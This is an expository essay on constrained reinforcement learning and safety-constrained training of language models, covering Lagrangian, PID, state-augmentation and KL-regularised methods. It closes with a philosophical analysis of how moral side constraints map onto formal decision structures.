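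Zahavy and colleagues turn each problem into a game between a "policy player", an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and a "cost player", which issues a new reward function every round. For imitation, the cost player compares the agent's past behaviour with the expert's and rewards whatever the agent has done too little of. For a constraint, it adjusts the Lagrange multiplier. They prove that, for suitable choices of the two players, the average of the occupancy measures approaches the optimum with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

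Despite its title, the paper also proves that for some convex goals no fixed reward has the right set of optimal policies, and it warns that an optimal dual variable is generally not enough to recover the solution. Reward is enough for these goals only if it can change during learning. The agent maximises a single number in every round, but no round's reward expresses the goal. The cost player's rule for setting the reward does, and it depends on everything the agent has done so far. This is a useful way to build constrained agents from standard parts, but it doesn't change the result that a limit has no equivalent reward function.

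### When only the last policy counts

The owner can use an average of policies if she can store them. She can keep Fast and Medium and pick one at random before each trip, choosing Fast with probability one third. In a small problem she can also average the occupancy measures and convert the result back into one policy. Neither option suits a large neural network well. Storing hundreds of networks takes a lot of space, and averaging their weights doesn't average their behaviour.

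Developers of language models normally release only the network they have when training ends, so guarantees about the average over training don't apply to the model people use. If the delivery owner stopped after round 1 of the cycle, for example, her vehicle would cause 4% harm on every trip, even though training as a whole had met the limit. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, study this problem for a developer who wants the most helpful model whose expected safety score stays above a threshold. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead makes the multiplier part of the state, so that the alternation can continue after training.

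Training the policy gradually, instead of solving for the best route every round, doesn't remove the problem. Li and colleagues show why with a bilinear game, in which one player picks x to raise the product x · y and the other picks y to lower it. The players settle only at x = y = 0. If both take small steps along their gradients, the updates are

x ← x + α·y

y ← y − α·x

Each step is at right angles to the line from the current point to the solution, so by Pythagoras it multiplies the distance to the solution by √(1 + α²), and the players spiral outwards. With α = 0.1, they are about 1.6 times as far away after 100 steps as at the start. The Lagrangian of the three routes has this form, with λ − 100 and f − 1/3 as the two factors, except that the share of Fast can't go below 0 or above 1.

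Szepesvári proposes changing the price much faster than the policy. As soon as the share of Fast rises above a third, the price rises sharply and pushes it back down. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the agent had to take the costlier action at least half the time. With a fast price and a slow policy, the policy converged to one half, but it oscillated and took worryingly long, in his view. With a slow price and a fast policy, the price converged while the policy kept swinging from one action to the other. According to Szepesvári, nearly all papers on two-speed learning in CMDPs use the second arrangement, though he says he has not seen a complete analysis of the first.

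### Steering the price

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update makes the price a running sum of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. The price keeps rising until harm is back at the limit, when it should already be falling, so the agent becomes too cautious. The price then falls for too long as well. PID control is a standard engineering tool for systems that overshoot in this way.

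Stooke and colleagues add two terms. With e as the current excess of harm over the limit, the price becomes

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · (sum of past e) + K_D · (recent rise in harm))

The first term raises the multiplier as soon as harm exceeds the limit, which damps the spiral. The last term responds to rising harm even while it is still below the limit. A vehicle that always takes the best route under the current multiplier would keep switching routes under any such rule, so the method relies on policies that change gradually, as neural networks do in training.

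The augmented Lagrangian, a related method, subtracts a multiple of e² from the objective. When the Lagrange multiplier is 100, this breaks the tie in favour of the mixture with exactly 2% harm. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the method to stabilise a network that learns a separate multiplier for each state, because separate multipliers make the oscillation worse than a single one does.

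In 2020, PID control achieved the best result yet on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. Later comparisons were less clear. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On one simulated-car task, the average safety cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of runs had safety costs of at least 83 with it and 64 without. The *Case Study* from the makers of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, reports that PID control markedly reduced the largest violations during training.

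Spoor and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 2,480 training runs on eight tasks. They set two cost limits per task and tried three kinds of multiplier: the plain update, a controller with K_D set to zero, and the best of 25 fixed values. No method was consistently best. The plain update kept the average cost over the last 5% of training within the limit in 12 of the 16 settings, while the controller and the fixed multiplier each did so in 9. Some misses were tiny, such as 25.35 against a limit of 25. Individual runs also varied so much that a method could meet the limit on average but exceed it in many runs.

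The fixed multiplier was too strict at one cost limit and too lenient at another. For a simulated ant that had to walk fast without exceeding a set speed, it produced an average cost of 0.5 when the limit was 25 and 506 when the limit was 400. At the lower limit, the ant's average return was about −2,600, compared with over 3,300 under the adjusted multipliers. Spoor and colleagues attribute smaller deviations to the smoothing they used when estimating the trade-off curve. A multiplier close to the value at which two policies tie would also produce jumps like these, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

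These figures describe the end of training, when most of the violations may already have happened. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured safety throughout training. Their controller estimates how harm is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, such as changes in the policy, and corrects for the drift before it builds up. Its largest improvements over earlier methods were a 74% reduction in the rate of violations and an 89% reduction in their size, with competitive rewards. The controller also starts with a target at the agent's current level of harm and tightens it smoothly to the real limit. This prevents overshoot by tolerating some violations early on, which is sensible in a simulator but harder to accept on a road.

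*LOCU* (2026) tested several settings for PID control on a task with more than one limit, and only a narrow range kept costs reasonably steady. Zhang and colleagues derive a minimum setting for their controller that guarantees stability, but calculating it requires bounds on the drift, which a designer would have to know or guess.

Like the policy, the price can jump. A price-setter that responds fully picks the worst price for the vehicle, which is the highest one allowed if the vehicle takes Fast and zero if it takes Medium. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a bang-bang response and replace the linear objective for the price with one that avoids it. Their method kept the average cost within budget in all six settings they tried.

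### Making the last policy converge

Regularisation adds a small penalty that makes each player's best choice unique. In the bilinear game, the penalty can apply to each player for moving away from zero. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and the same step size as before, the players spiral inwards, and after 100 steps their distance from zero has shrunk to about 0.6 of what it was. However, the penalty usually moves the solution. It doesn't here, because the solution is at zero, but a vehicle with such a penalty would settle slightly away from the best mixture. Regularising only the policy also leaves the multiplier free to jump, as Yu and colleagues note for methods that reward randomness.

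Optimistic updates do not change the solution. Each player estimates the next gradient as twice the current one minus the previous one. In the bilinear game, this anticipates the rotation, and the distance to the solution again falls to about 0.6 after 100 steps.

Li and colleagues combine the two by including the usual penalty for straying from the original language model in the objective and making the updates of both the policy and the price optimistic. The distance from the last policy and price to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor per step if some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, the rewards are bounded, and the original model gives every possible answer some probability. With a neural network, the last policy comes only within a distance of the optimum that depends on the errors in each update.

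Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a model that chooses between two answers and may give the better one at most 30% of the time. The optimistic method converged, while the plain one kept oscillating. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 27,000 prompts, using one learned score for helpfulness and another for safety. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and ended with higher scores for both. The comparison favours the optimistic version, because they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the plain method unstable, and the scores came from the models used in training. Only the multiplier update was optimistic in this experiment, and the policy was trained with a standard algorithm, so the result supports a simpler method than the one in the theorem.

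## Adding memory or regularisation so that one reward suffices

With a fixed penalty for injuries, the delivery vehicle meets a 2% limit only if it happens to break the tie between Fast and Medium in the right proportion. A designer can remove the tie by giving the vehicle a record of the harm it has already caused or risked, so that the right choice depends on the record. Another way is to add a term to the objective that keeps the vehicle's policy close to an existing one, as developers of language models routinely do. Either change lets her train the vehicle on one fixed formula, but the added term is not a reward in the usual sense.

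### Storing the remaining budget

Suppose the owner sets a risk budget of 60 points for the vehicle's next 30 trips. Each trip uses up its chance of harm in percentage points, so Fast uses 4, Medium 1 and Slow 0, and the total may never exceed 60. This is a sure constraint on the total. Whether the vehicle may take Fast depends on how much of the budget is left, so including that figure in the state turns the constraint into a ban on certain actions in certain states. The vehicle may not take Fast with fewer than 4 points left, or Medium with none left. A finite penalty can enforce such an act constraint because Slow is always permitted. The best policy takes Fast on ten trips and Medium on twenty, which uses exactly 60 points. Its average reward is 8 per trip, the same as the coin toss, without any randomness.

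Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do the same for any cost that is never negative. With a budget d, a cost l(s, a) and a discount factor γ_l for costs, the remaining budget z follows the rule

z₀ = d

z_{t+1} = (z_t − l(s_t, a_t)) / γ_l

Dividing by γ_l accounts for discounting, which makes later costs count for less, so the same budget covers more of them. The agent receives its usual reward while z is at least zero, and −n on every step once z falls below zero. Costs can't be negative, so a run that has overspent never recovers. Sootla and colleagues prove that, for any finite n, the agent can act optimally using only the current state and z. If n is infinite and an optimal policy still has a finite expected cost, that policy stays within the budget with probability one and is at least as good as any other policy that does so.

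Their 2022 experiments on a simulated double pendulum showed why a designer might want this. Two algorithms designed to meet the limit on average did so, but they put the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others. Single runs varied widely, and some went far over the limit. The same learning algorithm with the budget in its state did best overall. With the penalty but without the stored budget, it was too cautious and left much of the budget unspent. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of bad runs, but values of 10,000 and more brought some back, probably for numerical reasons. On a harder robot task, a few runs still broke the limit, so "probability one" applies to the exact solution rather than to what a neural network learns.

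The stored budget also makes the limit easy to change. Sootla and colleagues trained one policy on random budgets between 5 and 100, then ran it with budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining. But each limit adds a number to the state, and the agent may need more data to learn. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

A budget can count actual injuries instead of risk. If the owner allows one injury in 20 trips, the vehicle may take any route until it injures someone, and only Slow afterwards. It earns most by taking Fast every day until then, which gives it a 56% chance of injuring someone over the 20 trips. Once the allowance is gone, a penalty for injuries again has to fit the harm rates in the town. The owner can avoid this by penalising any route that could injure someone, but has to know which routes those are.

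*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) combines a stored total with penalties to handle other kinds of limit, including limits on the average cost, the probability of going over budget, and the average cost of the worst few per cent of runs.

### Storing the excess or the price

A limit on a long-run average lets later caution make up for earlier harm, so the record has to fall as well as rise. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, store z, the total excess over the limit so far. Their agent receives

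r(s, a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the excess after the step. The function Φ is 0 when there is no excess, Λz²/(2W) for an excess up to W, and Λ(z − W/2) beyond that. Over a whole run the Φ terms cancel, leaving the total reward minus Φ of the final excess.

Suppose the vehicle makes 900 trips, and Λ is 2 and W is 30. Measured in percentage points of risk, a Fast trip adds 2 to the excess and a Medium trip subtracts 1. Any mix of the two that ends with excess z earns 7,200 + z, so the vehicle maximises z − Φ(z), which is highest at z = 15. It makes 305 Fast trips, five more than the limit allows, for an average risk of 2.02%. It overshoots slightly because Φ is almost flat near zero. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm's total excess and the reward it loses while learning both grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic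 factors. The excess per step therefore shrinks towards zero. No efficient algorithm had achieved these rates for such a general class of problems. However, the algorithm needs a large memory, since for 10,000 steps it distinguishes about four million levels of excess for each original state.

This is a scalar reward, since it is a fixed function of the enlarged state and the action. But it expresses a different goal from a limit on the average over all possible runs. It penalises the excess within each run, so it satisfies independence, as does the earlier goal about a fleet's total injuries.

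The designer can also store the Lagrange multiplier. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the agent first learns a single policy that takes the multiplier as an input. It trains on many values of the multiplier, holding each one fixed while it learns. After training, the agent updates the multiplier as it acts but no longer changes the policy. For the delivery vehicle, the learned policy is to take Fast when the multiplier is below 100, Medium between 100 and 300, and Slow above 300. The updates then produce the familiar cycle of Fast, Medium, Medium for as long as the vehicle drives.

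The price serves as a memory of how far the agent has fallen short. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites, and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. At the best prices all policies score equally, but while the prices keep updating, the agent stays at one site until its shortfall at the other raises the price there. If some policy meets every limit with room to spare, and the measurements used in the updates are unbiased, the long-run average within each run meets the limits with probability one. The average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In a simulation where the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

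If someone freezes the multiplier λ after training, the vehicle takes the same route on every trip. It is also debatable whether this method uses one scalar reward. The formula r − λ · (c − limit) is a fixed function of the enlarged state, but the policy doesn't maximise its sum, because in training λ never responds to the agent's actions. An agent that foresaw the changes in λ could exploit them by taking Fast when λ is 99.5, where the penalty for exceeding the limit is smaller, and then collecting credit for Medium trips at 101.5 and 100.5. It would gain only 0.03 over that cycle, but the gain grows with the step size. The method is better described as a separate reward for each value of λ, with an outside rule that chooses between them.

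### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers of language models seldom maximise a learned score alone, because the quality of the answers tends to fall when they do. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

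It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. For a language model, the state is the prompt and a whole answer can count as one action.

This penalty removes the tie. Fix a price λ and write q(a) = r(a) − λ · c(a). The agent maximises

Σ π(a) · q(a) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define the policy

π_λ(a) = π_ref(a) · exp( q(a) / β ) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for q(a) and substituting the result turns the objective into

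β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the unique optimum. It gives positive probability to every action the reference policy can take, so it randomises whenever the reference does.

For the three routes, take a reference that chooses each route equally often, and let β be 1.

| Price per injury | Fast | Medium | Slow | Harm | Reward |
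|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 9.8 |
| 100 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 2.3% | 8.2 |
| 114 | 36% | 55% | 9% | 2.0% | 7.8 |
| 200 | 4% | 71% | 26% | 0.8% | 6.3 |

Harm now falls smoothly as the multiplier λ rises, instead of jumping at λ = 100. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that it falls at a rate equal to the variance of harm divided by β. Harm reaches 2% when λ is about 114, and the policy at that value, π_λ, is the best one within the limit. Any other policy within the limit has an objective no higher than its Lagrangian, which is lower than the Lagrangian of π_λ. The Lagrangian of π_λ equals its objective because its harm is exactly 2%. A single known value of λ is therefore enough, whereas the worst-case formulation of Liu and colleagues needed a range of values to avoid the tie.

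The KL term changes the solution, as regularisation usually does. The vehicle takes Slow on 9% of its trips and earns 7.8 instead of 8. With β at 0.1, the best policy is almost exactly the original mixture, and the penalty on harm is about 102. But at that β, a penalty of 100 gives 2.5% harm, so weak regularisation nearly restores the tie.

The KL term depends on how likely the agent was to take an action, so it isn't a reward on actions and can make a particular mixture of actions uniquely optimal. When the vehicle takes Fast, the term subtracts 0.08 if the vehicle takes Fast 36% of the time, and 1.10 if it always takes Fast.

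Like the earlier penalties, the penalty of 114 does not carry over to other settings. If the reference policy took Fast on 60% of trips and the other routes on 20% each, the right penalty would be about 148, and a penalty of 114 would lead to 2.8% harm. Lowering the limit to 1% with the original reference policy requires a penalty of about 177. The right penalty also depends on the mix of situations. If half the vehicle's days are quiet and only Slow is open on them, a penalty of zero is enough, because the vehicle causes 3.8% harm on busy days and 1.9% overall. If the quiet days stop, its overall harm rises to 3.8%. For a language model, the mix of situations is the mix of prompts that users send.

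### Training language models under an average limit

In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which most later work builds on or uses as a baseline. They asked people separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmful, and used these comparisons to train a reward model and a cost model. They then trained the language model to maximise its average helpfulness score while keeping its average cost at or below zero and staying close to the reference model. Safe RLHF adjusts the Lagrange multiplier during training, which risks oscillation.

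Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the adjustments. Since π_λ has an explicit formula, the dual function does too, and a developer can estimate it from answers that the reference model has already given. Their method has two stages:

1. Collect answers from the reference model, score them for helpfulness and safety, and compute the best price from the scores.
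2. Train the language model once, on helpfulness plus that price times the safety score, with the usual KL term.

They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that gave both harmless and unsafe answers, using 1,000 prompts with 128 answers each to find the weight on safety. For eight required safety improvements, from −1.4 to 5.4 on the safety model's scale, the first stage predicted the trained models' safety well, and the models nearly met the requirements. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, the method gave more safety at any given level of helpfulness than the others tested, including a model trained with Safe RLHF. A variant that learned directly from people's preferences, without separate scoring models, did slightly worse. The weight settled with about 600 prompts, but it came out too high with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, especially under strict requirements.

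The guarantee assumes that training can produce any probability distribution over answers. Li and colleagues object that a neural network may not be able to represent the exact optimum. The network's actual cost may then differ from the predicted cost, so a developer still has to measure it after training.

The meaning of the limit depends on the cost model. Comparisons show only which of two answers to the same prompt is worse. Adding 5 to the cost of every answer to a prompt leaves all the comparisons unchanged, but it could push the average over the limit. Safe RLHF therefore adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones. Huang and colleagues instead require an improvement over the reference model, and such shifts don't change the size of that improvement. In both cases, the model meets a limit on scores that may not measure harm correctly.

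The same weight λ can also guide a model without retraining it. LARA (Chittepu et al., 2026) computes λ from a small set of prompts, samples several answers from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest r − λ · c. In tests on two 3-billion-parameter models, values of λ below the computed one broke the limit, and higher values met it but made the answers less helpful. On 1,024 test prompts, LARA was the best of the methods that leave the model unchanged and did about as well as one of the retraining methods. Safe RLHF still gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety.

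Chittepu and colleagues say that picking the best of several answers corresponds to the constrained optimum, but the match is only approximate. The choice depends on the order of the scores, so harm again jumps as the penalty on it changes. If the delivery vehicle draws four routes at random and takes the one with the highest score, its harm is 3.4% when the penalty is just below 100 and 1.5% when it is just above, and no penalty between 0 and 300 gives 2%. Averaging over many prompts smooths out these jumps, which may explain why the computed penalty worked in the experiments.

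It is also unclear how much the penalty improved the answers. When GPT-4o mini judged them, the results hardly changed with the penalty. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models used in the main evaluation. That is plausible, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, that the changes affected the scoring models' ratings more than they would affect a reader's judgement.

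### Limits on single answers

A limit on average cost allows severe harm on a few prompts if the rest are safe enough. If a model's cost is −1 on 99% of prompts and 50 on the other 1%, its average cost is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. Offsetting was arguable for the owner's fleet, but it is much harder to defend for a language model, because a polite answer to a cooking question does nothing for someone harmed by instructions for making a poison.

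Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness, that an estimate of the average cost may be too low by chance. They split the prompts in two and train a model on one part under a deliberately strict limit. They use the other part to compute an upper bound on the model's average cost, and release the model only if the bound is within the limit. Suppose the measured average is −0.1, the standard deviation is 2 and the limit is zero. With 1,000 test prompts, the 95% upper bound is just above zero, so the procedure returns no solution. With 4,000 prompts and the same figures, the bound is about −0.05 and the model passes.

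A developer can choose the maximum probability that the procedure releases a model that breaks the limit. In tests on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the procedure produced safe models with high probability. The guarantee covers only the average cost, so the model with a cost of 50 on 1% of prompts would pass with enough data. It also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and it is only approximate because the t-test used here treats the sample average as normally distributed. A related method from 2026, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs to catch rare but severe failures.

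*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that adjusting a multiplier guarantees the limit only on average over training, while attackers look for the individual prompts on which it fails. The method trains its cost model on labels that mark answers as safe or unsafe, and replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that is zero until the cost passes the limit. It won 60% of comparisons judged by people. If the penalty applies to each answer separately, it is an ordinary reward on actions, and a safe answer to one prompt can't offset an unsafe answer to another.

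The stored budget is another way to limit each answer. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the construction from *Sauté RL* while a model writes. The state consists of the prompt, the answer so far and the remaining safety budget, which each new token (a word or part of a word) can reduce. The method leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small network that estimates how each possible continuation will turn out. A search then keeps the most promising ones.

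Ji and colleagues prove that a policy with finite expected cost in this problem is safe with probability approaching one. In their tests, 91.04% of answers were safe with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which had been trained for safety. Alpaca-7B's roughly 9% of unsafe answers are consistent with the theorem because it applies to the ideal policy, whereas the system people use searches only some continuations and relies on learned estimates.

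### What training can guarantee about a ban

Developers call some bans on a model's behaviour hard constraints, such as a ban on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. In training with a KL term, no finite penalty can reduce the probability of a banned answer to zero if the reference model could give that answer. Suppose the owner bans Fast and subtracts 10 from the reward whenever the vehicle takes it, with equal reference probabilities and β at 1. Without the KL term, any penalty above 3 would keep the vehicle off Fast. With it, the vehicle still takes Fast about once in 1,150 trips. A penalty of 17 reduces the probability to less than one in a million, and each further unit divides it by about 2.7.

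A developer can give banned answers a probability of exactly zero by removing them from the options, for instance with a filter. The KL term then poses no problem, since the reference model can't give those answers either. But the filter has to recognise every banned answer, including answers made of harmless parts but dangerous as a whole.

Testing leaves a similar gap. If 10,000 test prompts produce no banned answer, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate of banned answers is below 0.03% on prompts drawn in the same way. A model that answers a million such prompts a day could still give up to 300 banned answers a day. The rate could be higher on prompts from people who are trying to get round the ban, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

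## Which formal structure a moral side constraint has

Some bans hold no matter how useful the banned answer would be. Such a ban resembles what moral philosophers call a side constraint. The term comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick held that people's rights limit what anyone may do to them in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) illustrates this with a choice between killing one innocent person and letting someone else kill two. An agent who only wants to minimize rights violations would kill the one. Nozick called minimizing violations a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it, because a side constraint forbids the killing.

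Scheffler (1985) finds "a distinct air of paradox" in moral side constraints. If killing is so bad, it seems odd to forbid an act that would reduce the number of killings. Nozick answers that rights don't derive from the goal of reducing killings. The course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* explain that his constraint forbids people to kill but doesn't require them to prevent others from killing. A sheriff who refuses to kill an innocent person therefore doesn't violate the constraint, even if several others die as a result.

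### Four features

A side constraint is agent-relative. A constraint against killing, for example, forbids each person to kill, but it doesn't require anyone to reduce the number of killings by other people.

A side constraint may also be time-relative, meaning an agent may not break it now even to avoid breaking it more often later. In *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, Johnson (2019) considers someone who can avoid killing five people only by killing one. Agent-relativity alone doesn't protect the one person, since all the killings would be the agent's own. Johnson rejects the view that she may kill to minimise her own violations, and defends constraints that are relative to both agent and time.

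A constraint is absolute if no amount of good justifies breaking it, and has a threshold if some amount would. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, complains that Nozick avoids the question of moral catastrophes. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) accuses Nozick of sliding between "to some extent" and "entirely". A threshold can be part of the constraint itself, as in one of Portmore's examples, which forbids intentionally killing an innocent, unthreatening person against their will unless the killing produces at least 1,000 units of good.

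Finally, a side constraint is about acts rather than outcomes. In another of Portmore's examples, you have given one man a double dose of a slow poison, and Yasmin has given two people a single dose each. You then receive just enough antidote to save either your victim or both of hers. If the constraint limits how many people you kill, you must save your own victim. If it forbids the act of poisoning, you have already broken it and may save Yasmin's two victims instead. In a decision process, the difference is whether the violation occurs when the agent gives the poison or when the victim dies.

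### Five structures and two cases

A designer could build such a constraint into a decision problem in at least five ways. She could remove the forbidden actions from the agent's options (an act constraint), subtract a penalty for each violation, limit the expected number of violations, require every run to have none (a sure constraint), or give having fewer violations strict priority over everything else (a lexicographic objective). Two cases show how these differ for an agent that knows what each action will lead to.

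In the killing case, five people will each kill someone unless the agent kills one person. If the agent counts everyone's killings, there is one if it kills and five if it refuses, so both a penalty and a lexicographic count favour killing. To rule out the killing, the count must cover only the agent's own violations. The lexicographic agent then refuses however many lives are at stake. So does an agent that must have no violations in any run, or one whose available actions don't include killing. An agent with a penalty refuses only up to a threshold. If each life is worth 1 and the penalty is 1,000, it won't kill one person to save five, but it will once the net gain exceeds 1,000 lives.

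An expected-cost constraint gives the agent an allowance of violations. Suppose killing one person would save four lives on balance, and the limit is an average of 0.1 killings by the agent. The best policy is then to kill with probability 0.1, using the whole allowance. Someone allowed two broken promises a year would likewise do best to break the two that are most inconvenient to keep. If she had one left in late December, she would have a reason to look for a promise to break. Nobody who accepts a side constraint thinks of it as a quota. The problem disappears only when the limit is zero. Because a count of violations can't be negative, its average is zero only if the probability of a violation is zero, so the limit becomes a sure constraint.

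The promise case adapts an example from Hammerton's *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules* (2020). The agent has made one promise due today and five equally important ones due next week. It can keep all five if it breaks today's promise, and none of them otherwise. A time-relative constraint forbids it to break today's promise.

Under a penalty or a lexicographic count, the agent breaks today's promise, because one violation is fewer than five. Raising the penalty doesn't help. Breaking today's promise comes out ahead by 40 when the penalty is 10 per broken promise, and by 4,000 when it is 1,000. A large enough penalty enforces a ban when the agent always has a permitted course of action, but here every course of action involves a broken promise.

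Removing the forbidden action from the menu protects today's promise. Next week, however, every available action breaks a promise, so the menu is empty. A sure constraint already gives no guidance today, because no plan avoids all violations.

Discounting can imitate time-relativity. With γ = 0.9 per day, five violations a week away count as 5 · 0.9⁷, or about 2.4 violations today, so the agent still breaks today's promise to prevent them. If they are 16 days away, they count as about 0.93, and the agent keeps it. But the nine extra days seem irrelevant to which choice is right. For the agent to keep today's promise no matter how many violations come later or how soon, the discount factor for violations has to be 0. With a single reward, the agent would then also ignore all its future rewards.

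A lexicographic objective can avoid this by giving its first entry a discount factor of 0 and the other entries positive discount factors. An agent that applies this objective afresh in every state minimises each day's violations before it considers anything else. It has no reason to avoid making two incompatible promises, because making them breaks neither. Hammerton points out that a rule about present violations needs a second rule against making future ones unavoidable.

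| Structure | Agent-relative | Time-relative | Absolute | About acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions removed from the menu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty per violation | If it counts only the agent's own | No | No, enough good outweighs it | If the agent pays when it acts |
| Expected-cost constraint above zero | If it counts only the agent's own | No | No, it allows violations up to the limit | If the agent pays when it acts |
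| Sure constraint of zero violations | If it counts only the agent's own | No, it covers the whole run | Yes | If it counts acts, not results |
| Lexicographic count | If it counts only the agent's own | Only if it ignores later violations | Yes, except to prevent more of the agent's own | If it counts acts, not results |

### Constraints the agent can always obey

Most of these differences disappear if the agent can always avoid a violation. An agent can usually refuse to kill at every step, and when it can, the plan with the fewest violations is never to kill. The shorter menu, the sure constraint, a lexicographic count of the agent's own acts and a large enough penalty on those acts then all have the same optimal policies. Promises are different because they require the agent to act, and two promises can require incompatible actions.

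The philosopher Frances Kamm describes an apparent exception, which Portmore discusses. A man has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots someone else and puts the body over it. Intuitively, he may not shoot. But he will kill one person if he shoots and five if he doesn't, so minimising the number of people he kills requires him to shoot. Portmore replies that the agent should instead minimise acts of treating people as mere means, roughly, using them without their consent when they could reasonably refuse it. The bomber has already treated the five in this way, and shooting would add a sixth person. Counting these acts therefore gives the intuitive answer without being time-relative.

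Portmore doubts that anyone can construct a better example, in which a person must use one victim now to keep herself from using several later by an equally free choice. If he is right, a ban on killing hardly needs time-relativity as a separate feature, since it follows from counting acts and from the person's ability to refrain.

### Minimising one's own violations

Hammerton argues that every plausible constraint requires agents to minimise their own violations, either overall or at each moment. His main objection to the simpler rule "never break a promise" is that it gives no guidance when two promises conflict, because keeping either one means breaking the other, which the rule classes as wrong. In real life, the agent can usually also break both, and the rule doesn't even treat that as worse.

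One objection is that someone who breaks one promise in order to keep five others still wrongs the person she lets down. Hammerton answers that if she is to blame, she did wrong earlier, by making promises she couldn't keep or by failing to prepare. Suppose she admits in advance that she will break the promise, apologises, offers to make up for it, and is forgiven. He thinks that when the day comes, she has nothing more to feel guilty about.

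Portmore also quotes an example from Theresa Lopez and three co-authors in which Joe has promised to help three people move house, but can help either Mark alone or both Bill and Frank. It seems right for Joe to break his promise to Mark in order to keep his promises to Bill and Frank, but wrong for him to break it merely to enable someone else, David, to keep promises to them. Both judgements again fit a constraint that is agent-relative but not time-relative.

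A designer who prefers a menu restriction could add a fallback rule, so that whenever the menu is empty the agent commits as few violations as it can. The combined rule permits exactly the same actions as a rule that minimises violations at each moment. Hammerton uses this kind of overlap to argue that the original ban is redundant.

Defenders of the simple rule have other replies. According to Hammerton, Johnson accepts that every option in such a conflict is wrong but holds that the agent still ought to choose the one that breaks fewer promises. On this view, calling the act wrong shows that guilt is appropriate but doesn't settle what to do. A few philosophers deny that numbers matter at all. They would have the agent toss a fair coin, or hold a lottery that gives today's promise one chance in six and next week's five promises five chances in six. Both procedures are randomised, so no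 scalar reward can single out either. Steuwer, in *Constraints You and Your Victims*, appeals instead to the relation between the agent and the would-be victim to explain why people may not violate a constraint even to minimise their own violations.

Hammerton's argument is convincing for promises. He extends it to all constraints by imagining someone who must kill either one person now or several later. This is weaker, because an agent who can always refrain from killing never needs advice about which killing to commit. Different constraints may therefore need different structures. Counting the agent's own violations suits duties that can conflict, while removing the action from the agent's options is enough for a ban the agent can always obey.

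### Turning constraints into something to maximise

Consequentialism, in its simplest form, holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Some philosophers try to restate rival moral theories in this form, which they call consequentialising. James Dreier described the method in 1993, in a passage that Brown quotes. Whatever the rival theory treats as relevant about an act becomes part of the outcome. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the restated version counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. If the side constraint is absolute, Dreier gives that consequence a negative weight with lexical priority.

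Since the constraint is agent-relative, the value of outcomes has to be agent-relative too. Each person must rank the outcome where she keeps her promise and two others break theirs above the outcome where she breaks hers and they keep theirs. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Portmore argued that this approach works for any plausible moral theory.

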